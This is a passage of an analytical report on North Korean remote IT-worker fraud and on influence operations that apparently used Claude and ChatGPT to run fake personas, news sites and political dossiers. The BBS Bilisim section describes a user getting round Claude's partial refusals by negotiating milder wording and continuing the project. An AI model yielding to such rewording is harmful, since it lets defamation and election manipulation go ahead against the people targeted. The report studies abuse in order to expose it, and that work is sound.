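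A similar division of labor appeared in 2022 at an American start-up, where a Chonsurim operator became a senior leader and then commissioned up to $250,000 of work from other North Koreans.

### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

An American employer usually mails a new remote employee a laptop and expects it to connect from inside the United States. North Korean operators therefore needed someone there to receive it, and they turned to people like Christina Chapman of Litchfield Park, Arizona. She worked with them from October 2020 until October 2023, when investigators searched her home.

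According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the operators used 68 stolen American identities and defrauded 309 US businesses and two international ones. The businesses included a car manufacturer, an aerospace company and a major television network. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from Chapman's home, each with a note naming the company and identity associated with it. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

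Besides handling machines, Chapman forged the signatures of identity theft victims on payroll cheques, received wages in her own bank accounts and transferred the proceeds overseas. Prosecutors also charged three foreign nationals with laundering the money. A judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

Investigators needed time to establish how much the operation had earned. When prosecutors announced the charges in May 2024, the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024) reported at least $6.8 million. By February 2025, the U.S. Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million* put the operators' pay at $17.1 million. The count of identities also changed, from "more than 60" to "more than 70" and finally to 68.

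The later total works out to about $55,000 per employer, less than six months' pay at $10,000 a month, so many of the jobs must have been short or part-time. Over the three years, the operation brought in an average of $475,000 a month, about what 48 operators would earn at $10,000 each. None of the announcements gives the number of operators, though the government seized wages from more than 19 of them.

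Chapman had to forfeit about $285,000 that was on its way to the North Koreans and pay a separate judgment of $176,850. If the judgment reflects what she earned, her share was about 1 percent of the revenue, far less than the half that local partners in the Nisos cell took.

### Oleksandr Didenko's identity business

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian from Kyiv, sold similar help through his website, Upworksell, which offered identities and accounts for sale or rent to people who wanted to pass as someone else on freelance platforms. He also paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to keep computers in their homes. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, he managed as many as 871 identities, and his customers used them to get work at 40 U.S. companies. In messages, Didenko acknowledged that he believed he was helping North Koreans.

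His laptop farms held about 79 computers at one point. He sent or received $920,000 in payments beginning in July 2018 and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

Didenko's customers could switch to other facilitators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme* describes one who disliked the service at the farm in Virginia and, in September or October 2023, had him send the computer to Chapman in Arizona. Facilitators could thus lose business to one another, and an operator could change facilitators without rebuilding a persona. This customer's move turned out badly because investigators searched Chapman's home that October.

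The U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a third case, in which Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang also ran laptop farms.

| | Identities | Employers | Computers | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chapman | 68 | 311 | More than 90 seized, 49 devices sent abroad | $17.1 million in pay to operators |
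| Didenko | Up to 871 | 40 | About 79 at one point | Hundreds of thousands of dollars in pay to operators |
| Wang and Wang | At least 80 | More than 100 | Not stated | More than $5 million in revenue |

Chapman's operators had between four and five employers for every identity, while Didenko had more than 20 identities for every known employer. Many of his identities may have been unused, or customers may have used them at companies that investigators never identified. The number of identities a facilitator holds is therefore a poor guide to how many operators they support.

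Laptop farms have persisted since these arrests. In October 2026, US authorities announced that they had searched more than 40 suspected sites in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices linked to more than 70 victim companies. That is fewer than five devices per site, so those facilitators operated on a much smaller scale than Chapman. Rubrik (2026), a data security company, quotes Ryan LaSalle of Nisos as saying that "hundreds of Americans" are happy to help. The figure is offhand but plausible. Even if 3,200 operators all worked for American companies, about 67 farms of Chapman's size could support them, though it would take many more of the Texan size.

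### The work and the route of the wages

Many operators do the jobs companies hired them for. Chonsurim's staff built software for betting and cryptocurrency companies, and one earned more than €200,000 from a European manufacturer in under a year. North Korean animators worked under false pretences on projects for HBO Max and Amazon. Employers did notice poor work, and one American company dismissed a Chonsurim developer soon after hiring him because he missed his deadlines.

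Some operators also steal. In the case of the 130 "IT Warriors", the U.S. Justice Department described workers who took source code and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid. Mandiant has seen more extortion attempts since October 2024, often by recently fired operators. Extortion gives an operator who is about to lose a job anyway a last chance to meet the quota.

Wages first go to an account that matches the persona or belongs to a facilitator. They then pass through payment services, banks or cryptocurrency to people who can turn them into money North Korea can spend. This stage needs its own staff. One North Korean banker in the Chinese city of Shenyang processed nearly $4 million in late 2023 using cards from Chinese banks. A businessman in Vietnam converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans over two years, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's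 *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, although IT workers had earned only part of that sum.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says operators generally owe half their income to the organisation that sent them. They also pay at least 5 to 10 percent to the government, plus cuts to partners and superiors. They may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent, or $500 to $1,000 of a $10,000 monthly income.

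### Testing the $800 million estimate

The U.S. Treasury Department said in March 2026 that the scheme had generated nearly $800 million in 2024, but did not explain how it reached the figure. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team had estimated $350 million to $800 million for the same year. These estimates can be tested by dividing them by what an operator earns and comparing the result with the headcount. Neither body published this calculation, and its accuracy depends on the earnings figures.

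The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) gives $10,000 a month as both the minimum quota and the average for North Korean IT workers abroad. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, published by 38North, a website that specialises in North Korea, gives typical earnings as $3,500 to $10,000 a month. In the MSMT's report, however, $3,500 is the lowest target that one manager in Russia set for his workers, and his highest was $100,000.

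Workers' earnings can differ from their quotas, just as the Internet Research Agency's output on Facebook differed from its quota. But the 130 "IT Warriors" worked for companies that made at least $88 million in about six years, or roughly $9,400 per worker per month if the workforce stayed the same size. An average near $10,000 therefore looks reasonable for an established operation, and $3,500 looks low.

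| Average monthly earnings | Workers needed for $350 million a year | Workers needed for $800 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,500 | About 8,300 | About 19,000 |
| $10,000 | About 2,900 | About 6,700 |
| $20,000 | About 1,500 | About 3,300 |

The largest headcount consistent with the early 2025 estimates is 3,200. At $10,000 a month each, that many workers would earn $384 million a year, just above the bottom of the revenue range. The smallest headcount is 1,450, and those workers would earn $174 million. To reach $800 million, 3,200 workers would have to average almost $21,000 a month.

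Many operators hold several jobs, but this explains the gap only if the $10,000 average is too low, because an average per worker already includes income from all of that worker's jobs. An average of $21,000 a month is about $250,000 a year, close to the $300,000 that US agencies have given as the most an individual can earn. Some operators apparently earn far more than $300,000, but the workforce as a whole is unlikely to come near it.

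Uncounted workers could explain more of the revenue. The headcounts date from early 2025, after China had sent some workers home, so they exclude people who earned part of the 2024 revenue and then left. The UN panel's range of 3,000 to 10,000 workers abroad includes 6,700. The official counts may also leave out the non-North Korean "bidders" and local partners who do part of the work.

It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the share of wages that local partners keep. If a company pays $20,000 a month for a job and the local partner takes half, the operator brings in $10,000, so an estimate based on what employers paid would be twice the operator's contribution. If every job worked this way, about 3,300 operators could produce $800 million in wages, but only half of that would reach North Korea. Only some jobs work this way, so this can explain at most part of the gap.

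Theft probably adds little in a typical year. In 2024, suspected IT workers stole cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million from Munchables, an online game, but 38 North notes that they struggled to move it. Even if the estimate includes the full amount, the theft leaves more than $700 million unexplained.

The simplest explanation is that $800 million is an upper bound. It matches the top of the monitoring team's range, and the United States is one of the governments that supply the team's information, so the Treasury may have quoted the high end of the same estimate. The published headcounts and earnings fit a figure nearer $350 million better. A figure close to $800 million would require at least twice as many workers as the eleven governments say they can document.

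### What 38 North found missing

38 North praises the monitoring team for its detail on companies, locations and earnings, but objects to treating IT workers as an extension of North Korea's hacking units. Some operators do help hackers or steal cryptocurrency themselves, but the team does not establish whether their main task is still earning wages or they now have a mixed role, or whether they cooperate with hackers routinely or occasionally. The thieves at Munchables could write the relevant software but showed little skill at laundering, which suggests they were not professional hackers.

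Estimates of manpower depend on whether the state can move people freely between IT work and hacking. If it can, a fall in the number of IT workers may only mean that some have become hackers. If the skills differ as much as the Munchables case implies, the two workforces have separate limits.

Another criticism is that the monitoring team lists many ways of moving wages but does not show how they fit together. As a result, it is unclear which middlemen North Korea could easily replace and how many facilitators the scheme needs in total. 38 North also complains that governments and companies with few staff will struggle to act on such a scattered set of cases.

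### New occupations and a case in South Korea

The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) collects cases from the security firm Huntress. In February 2026, Huntress flagged three employees of an Australian healthcare company as suspected North Koreans posing as Chinese. In August, it investigated a sales and marketing employee, hired 13 days earlier, who appeared to be using a real person's identity.

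The second case is stronger evidence of a change in occupation because a sales job requires different skills, above all fluent conversation. Operators used to avoid video calls partly because they lacked that skill. Healthcare companies also employ programmers, and North Koreans had done IT work for such companies before. In 2023, for example, they obtained work with a Chinese regional hospital network. If more cases like the sales job appear, the pool of possible jobs will no longer depend on how many programmers North Korea can train. One recent hire, who may not have lasted long, is not enough to show that this has happened.

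South Korean police disclosed their first case in October 2026. *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) reports that a private company had hired a suspected North Korean under a false identity, who developed software there. Police had detected the case the year before and were still tracing the payments and looking for an organisation behind it. North Korean operators don't need a foreign language to work for South Korean firms, although a northern accent or vocabulary could give them away. CSIS notes that remote work is less common in South Korea than in many Western countries, which may be why the first known case came so late.

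## North Korean operators who depended on a chatbot

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some North Korean operators were holding software jobs they apparently could not do without Claude. It concluded that North Korea no longer had to train its IT workers for years before putting them to work. If so, North Korea has escaped part of the manpower bottleneck by giving untrained people a chatbot. Anthropic had good evidence that the operators depended on Claude, because it could read what they typed, but it could not see how North Korea trains its workers or how many it has.

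### What the operators asked Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes "a large number of accounts" but gives no count of accounts or people. Anthropic found some by following up public reporting on the scheme and others by exchanging intelligence privately with partners, and then banned them all.

Frontend development (building the parts of a website or app that users see) made up 61 percent of the operators' activity. General programming and scripting, much of it in Python, made up 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent, and backend development (work on the servers behind a website) 3 percent. Anthropic did not define "activity", so it is unclear whether an hour of coding counts for more than a one-line question.

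About 80 percent of the use was consistent with active employment. The three programming categories add up to 90 percent, so at least a tenth of all use was probably programming outside a job, such as coding tests and sample projects for applications. The large share of frontend work may also reflect limited skill, because a weak programmer can check a web page by looking at it, while mistakes in backend code are harder to spot.

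Anthropic's staff wrote simulated messages to illustrate the operators' real ones, which the company did not publish. In these examples, users ask what a smiling emoticon means and what a colleague meant by the first picnic of the season. They ask how to use Outlook, how to check that a programming language is installed, and what a database address means. Someone inventing a persona asks which country a university is in, and someone looking for work asks which programming languages have the most remote jobs in each US state.

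The operators also used Claude during coding assessments and, once hired, to answer colleagues who reviewed their code. Anthropic concluded that they did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. They needed step-by-step guidance even for basic frontend components.

### The claim about training

According to Anthropic's report, North Korean IT workers used to study for years at places such as Kim Chaek University of Technology and Kim Il Sung University. The regime could deploy only as many workers as it could train, which Anthropic wrote "likely created a bottleneck", and language models had "effectively removed this constraint". Anthropic dropped the hedges on the web page announcing the report, calling training capacity "a major bottleneck" and writing that "AI has eliminated this constraint".

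Anthropic also inferred that each operator could "likely" now hold several jobs at once that would have been impossible without AI. It published no figures for jobs per operator, length of training or size of the workforce. The report's statement that the operators kept jobs at Fortune 500 companies comes from public reporting, so the operators who asked about emoticons may not be the ones who kept those jobs.

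The scheme certainly ran without chatbots for years. Gerut (2025), in *North Korean operative reveals the inner workings of the IT scam*, interviewed a defector who had worked in it as a software developer for more than a decade. Christina Chapman's laptop farm had been running for two years when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it served more than four employers for every stolen identity. Operators presumably held some of those jobs one after another, but it seems likely that at least one operator held two at once.

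A simple model gives a rough idea of the effect on the workforce. Suppose North Korea has *C* training places and a course takes *T* years, so *C*/*T* new workers finish each year. If each then works for *S* years, the workforce settles at *C* × *S*/*T*. With illustrative figures of 1,000 places, a four-year course and ten years of service, that is 2,500 workers. Cutting the course to six months raises the yearly intake from 250 to 2,000 and the eventual workforce to 20,000. After two years, there would be about 3,500 more workers than under the old course.

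Published headcounts show no such surge. The estimate for early 2025 was lower than the one for 2023. Different organizations made the two estimates, so the drop may not be real, but a workforce that had more than doubled would be hard to miss.

Anthropic could still be right about training. If North Korea is short of identities, laptop farms or people who can get through an interview, easier training will only increase the number of trained people waiting for a job.

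### Weak workers and heavy users

Operators who struggle are likely to ask a chatbot for help more often, so a random sample of messages would probably overrepresent them. In a hypothetical workforce of 100, 20 beginners might each send Claude 50 messages a day while 80 competent developers each send five. The beginners would then send 1,000 of the 1,400 daily messages, or about 71%, although they make up only a fifth of the workforce.

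The way Anthropic found the accounts may skew the sample further. Operators who had already appeared in public reporting may be more careless than the rest, and developers who run an open-weight model privately would be missing from the sample.

Asking a chatbot for help also doesn't show that an operator couldn't do the work without it. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes North Korean IT workers who used AI to translate messages, answer technical questions and generate code. Microsoft notes that many ordinary employees use it in the same way, for example to help answer an email. It also says that AI let the operators meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains", which could describe a competent programmer working outside his field.

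Some of Anthropic's examples fit that reading better than others. One simulated user asks how to run Kafka, which passes data between programs, on Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. Experienced engineers look that up too. A good programmer who grew up in North Korea might never have opened Outlook, and questions about picnics concern English rather than code. The database address is harder to explain, because a developer with years of training should recognise one.

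Governments describe a more capable workforce. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which eleven countries issued that July, says the workers "often possess high-level skills" and that some may trade currencies with automated systems they built. The governments did not explain how they had assessed skill, and "often" allows for many weak workers. The security firm Flare, whose researchers obtained internal documents from several teams, describes the workers as ranging from very competent to inefficient. A mixed workforce would explain both the governments' description and Anthropic's examples.

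### AI from the application to the job

Other companies confirm that operators use AI at every stage of employment. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), a February case study, covers dozens of banned accounts. Their users asked ChatGPT for answers to technical and behavioural questions in interviews, though OpenAI did not see them use its speech tools. After apparently getting the jobs, they used ChatGPT to write code, solve technical problems and message colleagues.

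By June the work had become more automated. OpenAI's second *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) distinguishes core operators from probable contractors. The core operators tried to generate résumés automatically for each job description, while the contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications and to ask the core operators about pay. Some contractors appeared to be in Africa, posing as job applicants. The teams were therefore still hiring people for a task that is almost entirely text. OpenAI could not establish the users' nationality in either case or tell how many succeeded.

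Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* focuses on the facilitators. Okta, which provides login services to companies, saw facilitators sign in to AI tools that handle messages for many personas, translate calls, fill in application forms and run practice interviews by webcam. It could not see what they did after signing in, so it inferred this from the tools' features.

Okta concluded that these tools let "minimally skilled" workers hold software jobs long enough to send money home, and that jobs lasting weeks or months can pay if a team gets enough of them. Operators therefore need less skill. A chatbot may help a beginner keep a job for six weeks at a company that is slow to dismiss people, but that is far shorter than the eight years Chonsurim's developers spent with one American firm. Okta also saw job candidates sign in to free programming courses, so some were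 still training, though perhaps only for their next interview.

Microsoft reported that, to invent job applicants, operators asked AI tools for lists of plausible names and for the skills that job advertisements required. They used a face-swapping application to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. Microsoft had seen only early experiments with AI agents by March 2026, and people still chose the goals and targets.

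Google's evidence is less relevant to fake employment. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that AI has made attackers more productive at research and social engineering. According to The Hacker News (2026), one North Korean group, UNC2970, used Google's Gemini model to look up technical roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. But that group poses as recruiters to hack the people it contacts, rather than applying for jobs itself.

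An operator can therefore plausibly hold more jobs than before. The best-documented individual is "Jo", the subject of an NBC News investigation that a blog reposted as *'We've got a live one.'* (2026). He held three jobs and sometimes applied for 50 more in a day. Slashdot's *How One Company Finally Exposed North Korea's Massive Remote Workers Scam* recounts that Nisos knowingly hired him and sent him a laptop so that it could watch him. Jo was usually up by 5 a.m. US Eastern time and worked late into the night, often six days a week. Whatever help he had from AI, three jobs and a constant search for more still filled his waking hours.

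### Stand-ins for interviews

A chatbot can suggest answers in an interview, but a person has to give them convincingly on camera. North Korean teams have been paying foreigners to do this since at least 2024.

Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026) reconstructs the arrangement from the teams' weekly reports. An operator code-named Sea ran the LinkedIn profile of "Jack Long", an invented American programmer. Sea hired a developer in Iran, rewrote Long's résumé to match the Iranian's real skills, and applied for more than 100 jobs a day in Long's name. When a company responded, the Iranian took the call and solved the coding problems. If a stand-in failed an interview, an operator watched the recording and gave advice. Several operators turned candidates away because their English was too weak.

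Flare identified at least 14 Iranian recruits by name. At least four cells were recruiting in Iran, and at least two of the Iranians received formal offers from US employers. In September 2026 NBC News reported on the same recruits, along with others from Syria and Lebanon. *북, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (Hong, 2026) summarises that report in Korean and adds South Africa to the list of countries. Flare names Saudi Arabia instead, but one operator had written only "SA", which somebody may have misread.

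Once a stand-in has won the job, a North Korean usually takes over the work. Some stand-ins also sit tests or meet the employer in person. According to Hong, teams probably use stand-ins because identity checks have become stricter. Operators had been disguising their faces with AI filters, and some employers began asking applicants to make movements that reveal a filter, or to criticise Kim Jong Un. As employers learned to test for the filters, teams went back to using real faces.

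The wages on offer roughly indicate what the teams lacked. One letter offered $500 a month for part-time interviewing, rising to $2,700 once the recruit had a placement. A recruitment pitch promised at least $5,000 a month for a job in the United States, or $1,500 for recruits who only attended meetings while the North Koreans did the "hard coding". The team was apparently willing to pay another $3,500 a month for technical ability, which would make little sense if any untrained operator with a chatbot could do the same work. However, recruiters may exaggerate pay, and the one dated offer letter is from August 2024, when models were much worse at programming.

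More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. The FBI's October 2026 notice, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*, says dozens of teams are hiring Americans and others for a growing range of tasks, including appearing on camera, giving fingerprints and taking urine tests. Some teams pass whole jobs to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, for a fraction of the salary. They also pay people to fill in job applications by hand, even though AI tools exist for this.

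The FBI says the teams subcontract work to avoid detection, withstand arrests and hold more jobs at once. Only the last reason concerns a labour shortage, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has ended that shortage. If a chatbot let every operator do several jobs well, the teams could keep the whole salary. Subcontracting suggests that they can win more jobs than their own staff can do. AI may even have contributed to this by making it easier to apply for jobs.

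### A recruit with no technical skills

The best support for Anthropic's claim comes from an independent researcher who talked her way into two online workspaces used by a North Korean cell. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) follows "Jasmine", a new recruit with no technical skills or interview experience. Within days of her arrival, the cell gave her a persona and had her meet a client's chief executive. ChatGPT had written the persona's biography, including a timed five-minute introduction for interviews.

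The job clearly did not require years of university training. But the cell had recruited Jasmine as a "caller", chosen for her spoken English, and left the technical work to developers. Splitting one employee's work between two people allowed the cell to use someone without programming skills. She still needed English, which may have taken her years to learn, and the cell kept a separate channel for English.

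One of the developers billed clients for work on Auth0, a login service, while telling colleagues that he had no experience with it. McKenzie does not establish whether a chatbot made up for his inexperience.

Another possible explanation for what Anthropic saw is that some of the users were callers. If someone like Jasmine asked Claude what a piece of code meant before a meeting, she would look just like a software engineer who could not program, even if a competent colleague was doing the work. According to the July alert, several people often operate one account on a job platform. If teams share Claude accounts too, a single account could contain both the caller's elementary questions and the developer's difficult ones.

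### The missing measurements

Four kinds of data would show whether AI has removed the training limit.

| Measure | What to expect if the limit has gone | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workforce size over time | Growth well beyond the number of people who complete long courses | Wide estimates that do not form a consistent series |
| Jobs per worker | More jobs each, without more subcontracting | Three for Jo, and no average from before 2022 |
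| Length of training | New developers start within weeks | Jasmine started within days, but as a caller |
| Time until dismissal | Untrained developers keep jobs about as long as trained ones | Flare found that teams struggled to keep jobs |

Better headcounts will take time. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* cites US court records, but the figures in those records match one government's figures for 2021 and do not measure any growth since then.

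Employers could supply the rest more easily, since they have the code and know when they hired and dismissed each suspected operator. Comparing jobs that began before November 2022 with later ones would show whether operators now last longer or do more work, although employers have also become better at spotting them. The teams hold even better records. According to the FBI, most operators have to record their screens so that superiors can track their work. If investigators seized enough of these recordings, they could see how much code an operator writes, how much a model writes, and what happens when the model makes a mistake.

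Anthropic's ban was also an unplanned test of whether the operators depended on Claude. Those who could not do basic tasks without it should have started missing deadlines as soon as they lost access, unless they immediately switched to another model. Anthropic did not report what happened to their jobs. It could still give the ban dates to the affected employers, who could check whether the operators' work got worse.

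## Single accounts that ran hundreds of fake people

A North Korean operator can hold only a few jobs even with a chatbot's help, because every employer expects work on time. One person can run many more personas in an influence operation if a language model does most of the writing.

Anthropic has reported four influence operations in which one Claude account or one firm ran roughly 100 to 1,000 fake accounts. Three were commercial, and Anthropic did not identify the customers. It attributed only the fourth to a state.

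| Operation | Run by | Sponsor | Fake accounts and outlets | Breakout Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of spring 2025 | An unidentified commercial service | Unknown | About 100 personas | Not stated |
| LKM Company | A French advertising agency | Unknown customers, with no evidence of direction by a government | About 70 news sites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts | Two |
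| BBS Bilisim | An Istanbul technology company | Unknown | About 1,000 X accounts and one news site | Two |
| "Deadshot" | One Claude user | UAE government officials (high confidence) | About 300 social media accounts and one front charity | Three |

### The network of spring 2025

The service that Anthropic reported in spring 2025 ran its personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. The Hacker News (2025) counts at least four campaigns. Some personas praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others discussed energy security with Europeans, discussed cultural identity with Iranians, supported Albanian figures, or promoted politicians and development projects in Kenya.

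Earlier operations had used language models mainly to write. This service also used Claude to decide whether a persona should comment on, like or share a real user's post, a decision that human operators make all day. The service kept each persona consistent across both platforms by updating a structured record of its traits, past activity and themes. Claude chose an action that suited the persona's politics and wrote any comments in the persona's voice and native language. It also wrote prompts for two image generators.

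People presumably still found the clients, obtained the accounts and decided what each persona believed. They also gave Claude standing instructions, such as to respond with humour or sarcasm when someone accused a persona of being a bot.

Without Claude, the service would have needed only six or seven people to run its 100 personas, at the Internet Research Agency's target of sixteen accounts per employee. It probably gained more from Claude's ability to write in many languages than from the savings in staff. A team that small would struggle to write like natives of Iran, Kenya and several European countries while keeping track of 100 invented biographies.

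The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, or at least 200 each. Liking a stranger's post may count as engagement, so this may have involved little contact. None of the network's posts went viral, according to an Infosecurity Magazine article that CISO2CISO reposted. But the service kept to moderate political views and wanted personas that would last rather than posts that would go viral, so a small audience does not prove that it failed.

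The Hacker News assigns the network no Breakout category. If contact with real users counts as reaching them, the network as a whole fits Category Three, because it reached several national audiences on two platforms. A single campaign aimed at one country might only be Category Two.

Anthropic considered the campaigns consistent with state operations but could not say who was behind them. The messages are weak evidence of state involvement, since both a government and a company selling office space in the UAE might pay to promote the country as a place to do business.

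### LKM Company's news sites

LKM Company's network looked like a collection of independent local newsrooms on six continents. Anthropic traced it to the agency through an account that used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The agency registered the sites' domains within a ten-week period in mid-2025, and most of the accounts that commented on the articles were created that June and July.

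Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists. The bylines named journalists who did not exist. Every prompt asked for the same format, with set lengths and a few links to other pages on the site, so the text came back ready to publish. The agency sometimes had Claude rewrite one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. It also added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries, leaving out the original context.

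The agency's people chose the countries and the slant, which depended on who was paying. They also had to set up the sites and accounts and deal with customers. Anthropic does not say how many people this took.

Claude spared the advertising agency most of the recruitment it would otherwise have needed. At a rough estimate of one hour to rewrite a news story, the 8,913 articles would have taken five people about a year of full-time work, which an agency could afford. But if the articles were spread evenly over 20 languages, each language would have needed only about 446 hours of work, or eleven weeks. The agency would have had to find up to 20 writers for less than three months each, and any of them could have talked about the job afterwards.

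Anthropic says the network focused heavily on Congo, although only 318 articles, or 3.6 percent, were about the country. Those articles generally supported the Congolese government's position on mining deals and its conflict with Rwanda. The social media accounts are better evidence of the focus. In the first few weeks, most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts had links to Congo, and the page for Congolese news became the most popular in the network.

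Some of the other 96 percent may have been filler. According to Anthropic, the agency designed the articles to improve its sites' search rankings, and a paid story is more convincing on a site with hundreds of ordinary-looking ones.

Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it could not confirm who they were. It found no evidence that any government directed the work.

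Most of the articles drew little visible reaction from real readers, and Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two. Anthropic gives no figures for search traffic, which would be a fairer test of articles written for search engines.

### BBS Bilisim's platform for Malaysia

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri sold a platform rather than articles. In its own documents, the company called the product a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but its public image was of a company that fights disinformation. Its main target was Malaysia, where the platform profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

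Here Claude replaced engineers and analysts more than writers. The user had it build the profiling system from census data, election data and millions of voter records, and aimed the system at divisions over race, religion and the monarchy. The user also worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make dashboards for managing the fake accounts, where a person could choose a target and set how many artificial views to send it. Without Claude, the user would have needed programmers for the dashboards and people who knew Malaysian politics for the profiles.

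Claude also supplied articles to an invented news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from May 2026. Claude rewrote stories from Malaysian media and from Russian and Chinese state outlets such as Sputnik and Xinhua, whose names the site removed. The platform's dossiers contained invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society organisations.

Claude refused some of these requests in whole or in part, including after it identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The user then negotiated milder wording and kept building. The refusals took up some of a person's time, much as a rejected draft does in Musser's model, but they did not stop the operation.

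The 1,000 accounts are the least remarkable part of the operation. During Malaysia's 2018 election campaign, long before a language model could have run such a network, 17,600 Twitter accounts used two hashtags against the opposition 44,100 times, or about two and a half times each. *#BotSpot*, by DFRLab, a research group that tracks online manipulation, found that most of the accounts were bots. Ordinary software can repeat a slogan or add a view because neither requires any writing.

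A customer can also buy fake engagement without owning any accounts. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, tested this market on seven platforms and received more than 100,000 units of fake engagement from over 30,000 accounts. Platforms removed just over half of the accounts the centre identified, their best result so far, but it concluded that fake engagement was still cheap and easy to buy.

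BBS's accounts seem to have done similar work. The user asked for one million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister, which would be 1,000 views from each fake account. The dashboards recorded results in the millions for a senior official's account, but BBS's own software produced those figures and Anthropic could not verify them. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two and saw no sign that it had spread into real communities.

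The request for views shows whom the platform favoured, but not that the prime minister or his government paid for it, because a firm that wants government work might offer a demonstration nobody asked for. BBS did pursue a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it won one.

The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reports that the youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association and the Barisan Nasional coalition responded to the disclosure by calling for a joint investigation before the next general election. In November the communications ministry told parliament that the regulator, which BBS had wanted as a customer, was still seeking information from Anthropic, according to an AFP story in Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026).

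### The operation linked to UAE officials

The fourth operation had a wider range of tasks than the commercial ones. It aimed to discredit the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in Egypt in 1928, and to answer criticism of the UAE over the war in Sudan. The Sudanese army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) recounts that UN experts and others have accused the UAE of backing the paramilitaries, and that the UAE denies it.

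One user set up Claude on a private platform as an assistant called "Deadshot". Across hundreds of sessions, a doctrine file gave Claude the same goal of breaking up the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The user could write this briefing once and reuse it, whereas a new employee would have needed a briefing, and later reminders, from somebody who knew the plan.

Anthropic describes five lines of work:

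- The user built and managed a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts.
- A front charity copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports that the operation had written.
- Claude ghost-wrote testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and the user made sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE. For this the user borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation.
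- Claude helped compile personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists.
- It also helped compile files on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, after they had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

Most of this is research and drafting, which a government would normally give to a small office of analysts and speechwriters. The user supplied the political doctrine and the real-world topics, and Claude turned them into briefs, reports, speeches and target lists. Some of the briefs were for senior UAE officials.

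Anthropic says one user ran the operation, but other people may have worked on it too. The user also funded the social media network, and may have paid others to run some of its 300 accounts. On 4 June 2026, X accounts in the campaign posted nearly identical graphics that blamed the Sudanese branch of the Brotherhood for instability in the region. One person controlling the accounts could do this with little staff, but 300 people would need a lot of coordination.

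The testimony also needed two people willing to read it out, and Anthropic contradicts itself on whether they did. It mentions ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" in its list of general trends, but says in its account of this case that it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience. The second statement is safer to rely on because it deals with the evidence directly.

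Anthropic linked the operation to UAE government officials with high confidence, partly because the doctrine file named senior officials as its intended recipients. A private contractor hoping to impress those officials could also have written such a file, and Anthropic does not publish the rest of its evidence or say who employed the user. But the company had a reason to be careful, since Abu Dhabi owns part of it, as Biddle reported in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026).

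The Category Three rating is based on activity across several social media platforms. Anthropic also described BBS's assets as spread over several platforms but rated that operation Category Two, so the difference between the ratings may not mean much. The scale also suits this operation badly, because forged testimony needs to persuade only the diplomats in the room, and a file on a member of parliament may have just one reader.

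### Why states hire firms

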